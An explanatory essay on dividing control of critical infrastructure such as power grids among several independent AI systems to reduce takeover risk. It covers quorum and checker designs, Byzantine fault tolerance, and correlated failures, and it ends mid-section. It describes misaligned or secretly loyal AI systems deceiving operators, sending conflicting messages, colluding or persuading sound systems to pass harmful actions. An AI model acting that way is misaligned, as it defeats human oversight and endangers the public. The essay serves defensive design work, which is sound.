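# Does splitting control across many independent AI systems reduce takeover risk?

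## What does it mean to split control among AI systems, and which takeovers could that stop?

Organisations have begun to use AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, to help run critical infrastructure (the power, water, communications, finance and defence systems that a society cannot do without). In power grids, the agents still mostly assist human staff. If agents come to operate infrastructure themselves, whoever controls the agents will control the infrastructure, and possibly nobody will control the agents. Some researchers propose to limit both dangers by dividing the work among several AI systems that different organisations build and run, so that no single system could seize a whole grid or army. For similar reasons, engineers have long put several computers into a spacecraft so that it can survive the failure of one, and constitutions have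 long divided a government's powers so that no office holds them all.

### Two forms of takeover

A takeover is the seizure of lasting, illegitimate control over a state or its essential systems, by AI systems or by people using them. A blackout that attackers cause and engineers repair within a day is not a takeover, because it does not last. Nor is a ministry's lawful purchase of an AI system to run the grid, because the ministry gains a good deal of control but does so legitimately. The limits of legitimacy are less clear. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly leaves the matter open, but says one plausible factor is whether whoever holds the power could use it against the interests of the people subject to it.

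The definition covers two forms of takeover. AI systems may seize control for themselves because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Or people may seize control through AI systems that obey them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, likewise says that a system may undermine human control either because it is misaligned or because someone designed or instructed it to do so.

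The difference matters when testing a system before deployment. A misaligned system may at some point disobey its operator, and a good test might catch that. An obedient system would pass a test of obedience even though it would also follow an order to cut the power to parliament. A system with a secret loyalty falls somewhere between the two. It has been trained to secretly serve a particular person or group, so it deceives its operator as a misaligned system might, but on a human's behalf. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post on how a small group could seize power with AI, argues that AI systems acting for themselves could use largely the same routes as such a group.

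Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the more common term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that term to include cases in which people passively cede control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Splitting control among AI systems does little to prevent either kind of loss. For example, engineers who have forgotten how to run a power grid by hand depend on AI as much when five systems run the grid as when one does.

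### Three ways to divide a power grid

As a thought experiment, suppose a country hands its national power grid to five AI systems. This is well beyond current practice. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results under human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for such infrastructure. The paper calls this a first step for transmission network operators. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) likewise lists simulators and operational dashboards among the settings in which such agents work.

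The simplest way to split control is a partition by territory, in which each system runs one region, setting the output of its power stations and opening and closing its circuit breakers without asking the others. A partition limits the damage that one compromised system can do directly, where "compromised" means that the system would act towards a takeover, whether because of misalignment, hidden instructions or an outside attack. It gives no protection inside that system's region. How much the limit helps therefore depends on where the boundaries fall, since a region that holds the capital, the military headquarters and the main data centres might be all that a takeover needs.

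Under a quorum, the five systems jointly control the whole grid. Each receives the same measurements and judges every significant action independently, and the breakers respond only after a set number of systems (the quorum) approve. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose this for AI in general, based on voting rules that keep computer networks working when some of the computers misbehave.

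In the last design, one system runs the grid and the other four check it. The checkers can approve or veto but cannot send commands to the breakers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a version of this built for cloud computing, combined with a quorum among the checkers. One agent proposes a change and attaches evidence. Other agents examine the proposal in sealed environments where they cannot alter anything. These agents run on different families of AI model and take roles such as security auditor or database administrator. They return signed votes, and certain roles hold a veto. A separate gate makes the change only after verifying the votes.

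In He and Yu's example of what the checkers have to catch, an agent short of disk space deletes a folder named "active", assuming it holds backups still in progress, but it actually holds the only usable restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to issue it, so ordinary access rules let it through. In tests built on 500 scenarios, a single checker approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the full panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on how risky the change was. A grid could tolerate that delay for planned switching, but not for the protective equipment that has to cut off a fault within a fraction of a second. The result is encouraging about mistakes but is weaker evidence about takeover, because the percentages measure errors of judgement spread over many proposals, whereas a compromised checker would fail on exactly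 the proposal that mattered.

Other proposals draw on these designs. In Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, separate AI systems propose, criticise, carry out and oversee plans, while humans choose among them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A speculative forum post, *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, describes several AI "guardians" of comparable capability, each from a different organisation, that monitor one another and must agree before any significant action.

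### Which takeovers these designs address

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* sorts possible AI takeovers by how many systems take part and whether they coordinate. One system could succeed alone, or a group could succeed by coordinating. Carlsmith also includes cases in which many systems seek power without coordinating and people still lose control, because the attempts happen close together or accumulate over a longer period faster than anyone corrects them.

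Splitting control is meant to stop an AI system that acts alone. In both the quorum and the checking design, one compromised system cannot get a harmful action through. Systems that coordinate could be harder to stop. Carlsmith observes that if the only way to restrain a powerful AI system is to surround it with other powerful AI systems, then all of them together, including the guards, may have enough power to take over. They might still be unable to organise a takeover, for instance because people monitor all their communication channels.

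A quorum handles uncoordinated takeover attempts better than a partition does. If two systems in a partitioned grid turn against their operators in the same week, they control the grid across two fifths of the country, even if they have never communicated. Carlsmith argues that attempts might coincide because a war or a disaster changes the incentives of many systems at once, and because one visible attempt may prompt others. Under a quorum, if three compromised systems pursue three different harmful actions, each action gets only one approval and none goes ahead. Any design can more easily survive attempts spread over months, provided that people notice each one and replace the system responsible.

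Using several AI systems helps prevent people from seizing power through obedient AI only if different people command different systems. If five systems all take orders from one minister, they offer no more protection than a single system would.

### Four kinds of independence

AI systems can be separate in their weights, their training, the organisations behind them, or the hardware they run on. An arrangement can easily have one kind of separation without the others.

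Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training and determine how it behaves. Two systems with different weights are different models, but they may be very similar. For example, a developer can train two models on the same data with the same procedure from different random starting points, or adjust one base model in several ways. Training models differently is a further step, which means using different data, methods and feedback. A single company can do this too, but one insider or intruder may then be able to reach all of its models.

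The developer, who trains an AI system, and the operator, who runs it, may be different organisations, so a group of systems can be more independent in who runs them than in who trained them, or the reverse. For example, five regional utilities might each have their own control room and staff but license the same model from one developer, so all five would depend on the same weights. Systems can also have independent hardware and networks but share software. The Space Shuttle, an example that deVadoss and Artzt use, had four main computers running the same software, so a flaw in its design could have affected all four at once. A fifth computer therefore carried independently written software. AI systems could plausibly have the reverse arrangement, with five unrelated models from five companies running in one provider's data centre.

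Each kind of separation guards against a different risk. Separate developers make it harder for one insider to plant a secret loyalty in every system, and separate operators stop one official from commanding them all. Separate hardware and networks limit how far an intruder can spread. Only different training addresses the risk that all five models learned the same unintended aim. If the models differ only in their weights, the separation guards mainly against accidents specific to one training run.

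Even five models that are independent in all these respects can rely on the same sensors and equipment. Chin and colleagues break control into a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A quorum divides the decision-making. If all five systems read the same meters, a false reading can lead five sound models to approve the same harmful action. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on AI agents in electricity distribution and finds no study that corrupted the evidence used by both an agent and the gate checking it. The systems can also share the equipment that carries out their decisions. He and Yu assume that their gate runs on a trusted machine, and an intruder who controls the switchgear directly can act without the models' approval.

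### The arithmetic for five systems

Now suppose that each of the five systems has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The 10% is illustrative, and it refers to a lasting condition of the system, not its error rate per decision. If a single system ran the grid, there would be a 10% chance that the grid was under the control of a compromised system.

Under partition, the chance that all five systems are sound is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that an unsound system controls at least one region, compared with a 10% chance that a single system running the whole grid is unsound. But the chance that unsound systems control all five regions is only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and the average share of the grid they control is still 10%. Partition therefore makes losing the whole grid much less likely but losing part of it more likely. If control of a fifth of the grid is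 enough for a takeover, partition is worse than using a single system.

With a quorum of three, a harmful action needs at least three compromised systems. There are ten ways to pick three systems out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%, and the chance of all five is 0.001%. The total is 0.86%, about a twelfth of the 10% risk with a single system.

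A higher threshold lowers the figure further, but it also makes it easier for compromised systems to block an action that the grid needs, such as disconnecting a failing line. When an action requires more approvals, fewer refusals are enough to block it.

| Approvals needed | Chance that compromised systems can force a harmful action | Chance that they can block a needed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
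| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five systems to agree makes a harmful action almost impossible, but it also lets any one of them block an action needed to keep the power on. With a threshold of three, it takes three systems to approve a harmful action and three to block a needed one. An operator could set different thresholds for different actions, such as unanimity for cutting off a city and a simple majority for routine switching, as long as someone trustworthy decides which threshold applies to each action.

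The checking design gives slightly different numbers, because a harmful action requires the system in charge to be compromised. If that system needs two of its four checkers to agree, the chance of a harmful action is 0.1 × 5.2%, or 0.52%. If any checker can veto, the chance is again 0.001%. The design's weak point is inaction, because there is a 10% chance that the system in charge is compromised and can fail to propose what the grid needs, unless another system can take its place.

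The gain from a quorum also depends heavily on how likely each system is to be compromised. If that likelihood is 20%, the chance that compromised systems can supply three approvals rises from 0.86% to 5.8%. At 50%, the chance is also 50%, no better than with a single system, and above that a majority vote is riskier than a single system.

All these figures assume that the systems' failures are independent. The 0.86% comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if one system being compromised makes it no more or less likely that the others are. If the five are always compromised together, every row of the table becomes 10% in both columns. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* requires only that the systems' failures not be "perfectly correlated". That condition is too weak, because failures can be far from perfectly correlated and still leave the risk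 close to 10%.

The figures also assume that the systems have equal power. Each has one vote or one region, and none can break into the others or mislead them about the state of the grid.

The calculation assumes that any three compromised systems would back the same harmful action, which could overstate the risk because systems with conflicting aims might not cooperate. But it also leaves out the risk that compromised systems could influence sound ones. If a compromised system can persuade a sound one to approve a harmful action, or strike a bargain with it, two compromised systems may be enough to make a quorum of three, and the chance of having at least two is 8.1%. If one compromised system can win over two sound ones, the relevant figure is the chance of having at least one, which is 41%.

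## How many compromised systems can a divided design tolerate?

The figures for five systems assumed that every system sees the same votes and the same state of the grid. A compromised system has good reason to break that assumption, for example by telling one partner that a line is overloaded and another that the line is fine. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may do anything, including send conflicting messages. The concept suits the study of takeover because it covers deliberate deception as well as breakdown. Tolerating such faults can take more systems than a simple majority vote requires.

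Below, *n* is the number of systems and *f* is the largest number of compromised ones that the design has to survive.

### Why three systems cannot tolerate one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, who are camped around an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If traitors can misreport what others have told them, this is possible with *f* traitors only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 generals in total, so one traitor requires at least four generals and two require at least seven.

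To see why three systems are too few, suppose that system A tells systems B and C whether to disconnect a power line. B hears "disconnect" from A, but C reports that A told it "stay connected". Either C is lying about A's order, or A gave two different orders. If C is lying, then A is sound and B must obey it by disconnecting. B cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must disconnect in both. But if A is the liar, C heard "stay connected" from A while B reports "disconnect", so by the same reasoning C must stay connected. B and C are then both sound but act on contradictory orders, and more discussion does not help because A can keep supporting both stories.

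On a power grid, contradictory orders could lead one system to raise a power station's output while another cuts the line that carries it. In a takeover attempt, a compromised system could tell some of its partners that the government has declared an emergency and tell the rest that it has not.

Adding more systems does not help if a third of them are still traitors. Suppose a method let six systems tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating two of the six. A single traitor among the generals would control only two simulated systems, which the method tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor, contradicting the result that they cannot. The bound also applies to systems that need only roughly matching settings, because Lamport and colleagues show that getting loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is as hard as getting them to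 agree exactly.

### How four systems manage it

With a fourth system, D, a simple method works. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of its three values. Suppose A is sound and orders "disconnect", but D misreports the order as "stay connected". B then holds "disconnect" from A and C and "stay connected" from D, so it disconnects, as does C. If A is the compromised system, B, C and D are all sound and accurately pass on what it sent. They end up with the same three values, even if A sent them different orders, and so reach the same decision.

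The number of messages this method needs grows quickly, because tolerating more compromised systems means relaying the relayed messages too. A single order takes nine messages among four systems, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. Later methods need much less communication. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols whose communication grows, on average, only with the square of the number of participants.

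Many designs rely instead on overlapping quorums. Suppose there are four systems, at most one of them compromised, and every decision needs three approvals. Any two groups of three share at least two members, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so at least one sound system belongs to both groups. A sound system will not approve two conflicting decisions, so conflicting decisions cannot both pass. With seven systems, two of them compromised, a quorum of five gives the same protection, because any two groups of five share at least three members.

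The general bound follows from two requirements on the quorum, *q*. First, compromised systems may stay silent, so the sound systems must be able to reach the quorum by themselves, which means *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Second, any two quorums must share more than *f* members, and the smallest possible overlap is 2*q* − *n*. Setting *q* to its maximum of *n* − *f* gives an overlap of *n* − 2*f*, which exceeds *f* only when *n* is greater than 3*f*.

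The size of the quorum matters as much as the number of systems. deVadoss and Artzt, who apply the 3*f* + 1 rule to AI, give an example with five modules, one of which may be faulty, and suggest acting once three or four have signed off. But if the modules have to agree among themselves, the quorum has to be four, because two groups of three could have only the faulty module in common.

### When fewer systems are enough

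If A has to sign its orders with a signature nobody can forge, B and C can show each other what they received. If A sends contradictory orders, both see its signature on each, so they know that A is compromised and can fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues show that, with signatures, generals can pass on an order consistently however many of them are traitors. Choosing an action by majority vote still depends on most systems being sound, so the requirement becomes *n* of at least 2*f* + 1.

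Signatures achieve this only if timing is reliable. A system must be able to tell that a message is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that stay roughly in step. Without a maximum delay, a system cannot wait for everyone, because the compromised systems may never answer, so it has to act after hearing from *n* − *f* systems, even though the others may be sound but slow. Malkhi and Reiter (1998) found in *Byzantine quorum systems* that, with no limit on delays, data stored on several servers needs *n* greater than 3*f* even if the data is signed. Without signatures, *n* must be greater than 4*f*. If, in addition, the reader does not know which failures the designers allowed for and has to accept the most common answer, *n* must be at least 5*f*.

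Relying on timing assumptions is risky for AI systems on a grid. A model may take longer to respond when a question is difficult or its server is busy, and an intruder who slows the network can break those assumptions without compromising any model.

A trusted actuator also lowers the number of systems required. The earlier figures for five systems assumed this arrangement, in which the breakers respond only after a set number of approvals, *k*. Because one device counts the votes, no compromised system can show different tallies to different partners. The threshold *k* must still be greater than *f*, so that the compromised systems cannot approve a harmful action by themselves, and no greater than *n* − *f*, so that the sound systems can keep the grid working without the others. Meeting both conditions requires at least 2*f* + 1 systems. Five systems with a threshold of three can therefore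 tolerate two compromised ones, whereas five systems that have to agree among themselves by unsigned messages can tolerate only one.

The table compares the two arrangements, again assuming that each system independently has a 10% chance of being compromised.

| Systems | Tolerated when systems agree among themselves | Chance of exceeding that | Tolerated with a trusted actuator | Chance of exceeding that |
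|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 27% | 1 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 1 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 8.1% | 2 | 0.86% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 3 | 0.27% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 4 | 0.16% |

Without a trusted actuator, five systems are worse than four, because the fifth adds another system that could be compromised without raising the number of compromised systems the design can tolerate.

The drawback is that everything now depends on the actuator. But the actuator only has to check signatures and count them, so it can be a simple program, which engineers can examine far more thoroughly than they can an AI model.

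Honest mistakes also reduce the number of compromised systems a design can tolerate. If one of five systems is compromised and a sound one misjudges a harmful proposal, the proposal has two approvals. A second misjudgement gives it a third, which is enough to pass it. So *f* has to include every vote that might be wrong, whatever the reason.

### Preventing harm and keeping the system working

If doing nothing were always safe, *f* + 1 systems that must all agree before acting would be enough. But as with the five systems earlier, a single compromised system could then block every useful action.

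In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) found the same trade-off in a method for combining the outputs of several AI models, some of which may be unsafe. The method addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a hidden message or a carefully planted flaw in code. It compares the probabilities that the models give to an output and treats the output as suspect if only one model would be likely to produce it, even if it looks harmless.

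In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, takes one output from it, and calculates how likely each model was to produce that output. It accepts the output with a probability that depends on the lowest of those figures. Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe one produces a harmful command 90% of the time, and each safe one produces it once in 10,000 times. The algorithm draws the command in about 30% of rounds but accepts it only about once in every 3,000 times it is drawn, so the chance of releasing it in any round is 1 in 10,000, the same as for a safe model. If the algorithm accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it gives no answer. The overall risk is at most the number of rounds multiplied by the average risk of the safe models.

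The user has to specify how many models to treat as safe. The guarantee against harm holds even if that number is one, but then an unsafe model can force the algorithm never to answer. The algorithm can also fail to answer without an attack, because two safe models may phrase their answers so differently that neither would be likely to produce the other's. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. This problem would matter less for a grid if the models chose from a short list of commands.

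### Groups that fail together

So far *f* has been a single number, as if every group of *f* systems were equally likely to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter instead have the designer list every set of systems that might all be faulty at once, and assume that the actual faults will fall within one of those sets. They give the example of servers in the same place, under the same administration, or with the same hardware and software.

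The condition for agreement is then that no three groups on the list together contain all the systems. Any two quorums must again share a sound system. One quorum may have to do without every system in one group, and another without every system in a second group, so the two may share only the systems outside both groups. If a third group contains all of those, the quorums may have no sound system in common. The 3*f* + 1 rule is the special case in which the list contains every possible set of *f* systems.

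The same condition appears in research on secure multiparty computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data to one another. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* gives the rule of no three groups for parties that may actively cheat. Hirt and Tschudi (2013) report that the rule relaxes to no two groups when the protocol may rely on cryptography or have a tiny chance of error, much as signatures relax the bound for generals.

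Suppose a grid operator buys seven AI systems from three developers, three from one and two from each of the others. If the systems could only fail separately, the design could tolerate any two being compromised. But a flaw in one developer's training, or one malicious employee, might compromise all of that developer's systems. The list of groups that could be compromised together then has three entries, one for each developer. Together these groups cover all seven systems, so agreement cannot be guaranteed. Buying more systems from the same developers, even 700, would not help, because the developers are in effect the three generals.

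If four developers supply two, two, two and one of the seven systems, no three developers supply all seven, so agreement is possible. This arrangement still gives less protection than seven independent systems would. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and its systems always fail together, the chance that two or more developers are compromised is 5.2%, the same as for four single systems.

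Suppose, slightly more cautiously, that the design must survive the simultaneous failure of one developer's systems and one unrelated system, perhaps one compromised by an intruder. Four developers are then no longer enough. The first developer's two systems and the fourth developer's only system could form one group, and the second and third developers' systems would form two more that cover the rest. Designs with five or six developers fail in the same way, so each of the seven systems would have to come from a different developer.

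A design with a trusted actuator is less demanding, because it requires only that no two groups together include all the systems. Three developers can meet that condition. But if one developer supplied five of the seven systems, it could win any simple majority vote by itself, so the actuator should require approval from two of the three developers, however many systems each supplied.

Systems can be grouped by more than their developer. If the seven systems from four developers run in two data centres, and an intruder could take over either centre, those two groups together include every system, so neither arrangement would be safe. The list of groups also has to reflect how models behave in practice, since models from different developers might share the same flaw.

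### Agreement on a wrong answer

deVadoss and Artzt propose a full agreement protocol for AI modules. One module acts as leader and proposes an output. The others tell one another what proposal they received, and once 2*f* + 1 of them have reported the same one, they commit to it. If the leader fails to win agreement, another module takes over. This prevents a dishonest leader from giving different proposals to different modules.

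deVadoss and Artzt's main example is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four conclude that an object on the road is a harmless plastic bag, one concludes that it is a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They present this as a success because, in their scenario, the module that votes to brake is mistaken. But the protocol decides by counting votes, so the car would also drive on if that module were right.

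The theorem does not guarantee a correct decision, because, as Lamport and colleagues state, their method can only make all sound processors use the same input value, and a faulty input device may still supply a meaningless one. They also want to stop a few traitors from causing a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That argument does not apply to the car, because failing to brake may kill someone, while needless braking is usually a nuisance.

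deVadoss and Artzt also favour different thresholds for different actions. The car could require unanimity to drive on and a single vote to brake, though a faulty module could then keep stopping it. For a grid the choice is harder, because neither action is reliably safe. Disconnecting a district and leaving it connected to a failing line can both do serious damage.

deVadoss and Artzt also propose that a supervisor flag, restart or replace a module that disagrees with the others too often. This could make matters worse, because if four of five modules shared a blind spot, the supervisor would remove the one without it. They acknowledge that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. That case matters most for takeover, since five models that had all learned the same unintended aim would pass every test of agreement.

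### Language models as voters

The theorems concern programs that follow a fixed procedure, which language models may not do even when they are uncompromised. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of AI agents on a simple task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds of discussion to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In 600 runs with no faulty agents, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

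These were small models. The version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the version with 8 billion, and much stronger models might well do better. When the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing, and rarely settled on a wrong value. A group like this running a power grid would more often fail to act than issue a harmful command. However, the malicious agents were instructed only to prevent agreement, and they could not tell different agents different things.

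A fixed procedure can repair much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents, using an even smaller model. In one set of ten trials per setting, the honest agents all agreed in 70% of trials with no malicious agents, 10% with two and 30% with four, although fifteen honest agents should in theory tolerate up to seven malicious ones. They then added a filter from classical computer science, in which ordinary code discards a fixed number of the highest proposals and the same number of the lowest before an agent sees the rest. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in every trial with two or four malicious agents.

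The filter even worked with more malicious agents than the theorem allows, but those agents were pushing towards the ends of the range, which is what the filter removes. An attacker that proposed values within the honest range could evade it, as Anand and Pappas point out. The lesson for a divided grid is to leave the counting to ordinary code and ask the models only for their judgements.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report going much further beyond the classical limit. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, groups of seven agents reach the right answer even when six are "Byzantine". The six were weaker models trying to answer the same questions, not attackers, and for each task the researchers had picked ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment shows that a group can find its most competent member. This does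 not conflict with the theorem, which concerns the worst that compromised members could do.

Zheng and colleagues' method gives more weight to agents with higher confidence, which it gets either by asking them or by examining the model's internal activity. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest weighting votes by each module's stated confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always claimed to be completely certain. When every agent could message every other, groups using self-reported confidence answered 43% of mathematics questions and 16.7% of commonsense questions correctly.

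Lee and colleagues' own method reached 80% and 83.3%. Each agent scores the others' answers itself, so a lying agent can no longer vouch for its own. It then discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number, as long as they score below its own. But the questions all had definite answers that a competent model could check. A proposal to cut power to a district during a supposed emergency may be much harder to check, and a persuasive attacker might earn a high score.

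### Where the value of *f* comes from

In each of these designs, someone has to choose *f*. The theorem's guarantee holds only if at most *f* systems are compromised, and the theorem provides no way to find out how many are. For example, with four systems and a quorum of three, two compromised systems can approve one decision with one sound system and a conflicting decision with the other.

To be safe, a designer can set the number of tolerated faults high. Anand and Pappas tested this by setting their filter for six malicious agents when there were actually none, two or four, and the agents still agreed in every trial. But the tests had fifteen honest agents to spare. In a design that only just meets the bound, tolerating each additional fault requires three more systems, or two more if the actuator is trusted, and the new systems must not fail along with the existing ones.

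Engineers can use failure records to estimate how often a pump or a processor fails, but records are much less informative about compromised AI systems. A system with a secret loyalty, or one waiting for an opportunity, could vote correctly for years and have the same record as a sound system until it cast a harmful vote.

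## How much protection is lost when redundant systems fail together?

With five independent systems, requiring three approvals cut the risk of a harmful action from 10% to 0.86%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a common cause, a single event or flaw that compromises all five systems at once. Each system's total risk is still 10%, so the chance *p* that it is compromised when there is no common cause must be slightly lower. Solving 0.02 + 0.98*p* = 0.10 gives a *p* of about 8.2%.

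The chance that at least three of the five are compromised separately is then 0.48%. The total risk is 2% + 98% × 0.48%, or about 2.5%, nearly three times the figure for independent systems. The common cause accounts for a fifth of each system's risk but four fifths of the group's. The correlation between any two of the systems is 0.18, on a scale where 1 means they are always compromised together.

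| Systems | Approvals needed | Risk if independent | Risk with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Neither adding systems nor raising the approval threshold brings the risk below 2%. If all five systems have to approve, the risk of a harmful action is still 2%, and there is a 36% chance that at least one system is compromised and can block an action the grid needs. Halving the probability of the common cause to 1% would bring the risk with five systems down to 1.6%.

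### Why separately written programs fail together

Separately built systems can also fail together even when no single event affects them all. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, a 1970s method in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. Its proponents hoped that teams who did not communicate would make different mistakes.

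Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that would fail on input *x*. The harder the input, the higher θ is. Two teams that work entirely separately are, in this model, two random draws from all those programs. On any particular input, both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that the program meets in use gives the chance that both fail:

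E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. E[θ]² is the chance that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even programs written by completely separate teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

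Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, two randomly chosen versions both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times as many. If one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

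Program versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others, not because inputs are hard overall. If every input caused half of all versions to fail, the versions would be useless, but their failures would be independent.

In the same example, majority voting leaves the failure rate at 0.5%, just as a quorum of three gained nothing when each of the five systems had a 50% chance of being compromised. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, a majority vote among three versions would fail on 65% of those inputs, and a vote among a very large number of versions would fail on nearly all of them. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of versions grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. If there are no inputs on which more than half fail, voting does not raise the average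 failure rate.

Voting works much better when even the hardest inputs cause only a few versions to fail. In an invented example from Eckhardt and Lee, an average version fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. A majority vote among five versions then fails about 100 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion runs takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

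The same reasoning applies to compromised AI systems, with training conditions taking the place of inputs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the industry's training methods are fairly sound and a 10% chance that they are badly flawed. Each system has a 5% chance of being compromised if the methods are sound and a 55% chance if they are flawed. The average is still 10%, and the systems are independent of one another given the quality of the methods. But with five systems and a quorum of three, the risk is now 6.0%. With seven systems and a quorum of four, it rises slightly to 6.1%, and with very many systems it approaches the 10% risk of a single system, because most of a large group will be compromised if the methods are flawed.

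### Using deliberately different methods

If teams with similar habits find the same inputs hard, an obvious remedy is to make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different development methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B. The chance that a version from method A and a version from method B both fail is

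E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions built by different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose half of A's versions fail on one particular 1% of inputs, half of B's fail on a different 1%, and none fail on any other input. A version from A and a version from B then never fail together.

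*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a real case in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Two of the programs had faults in similar functions, but one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. The correct answer was always 1 or 0, so the two functions were never wrong at the same time.

According to the review *Modelling software design diversity*, nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, meaning that versions built by different methods fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Estimating the covariance would take many versions from each method. The review defends a weaker claim, that two versions from different methods will on average fail together less often than two from the same method, as long as the methods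 are equally reliable. If one method is much less reliable than the best one, combining the two may give a less reliable pair than using the best method twice, even if the methods are very different.

Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread versions across methods when the whole system fails only if every version fails. Other things being equal, five versions from three methods should be split two, two and one, not three, one and one. The equivalent for AI systems is a rule that every system must approve an action, so a harmful action requires every system to be compromised.

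Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule of this kind for majority votes, and using different methods can even make the vote less reliable. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Versions from method A fail on the first and second groups, those from B on the second and third, and those from C on the first and third. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three methods fail on each group, so a majority vote among one version of each fails on 3%. An operator who wants a quorum of three out of five therefore has to consider how often any three would fail together, and cannot just choose the five most dissimilar suppliers.

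### What happened when people wrote the versions

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

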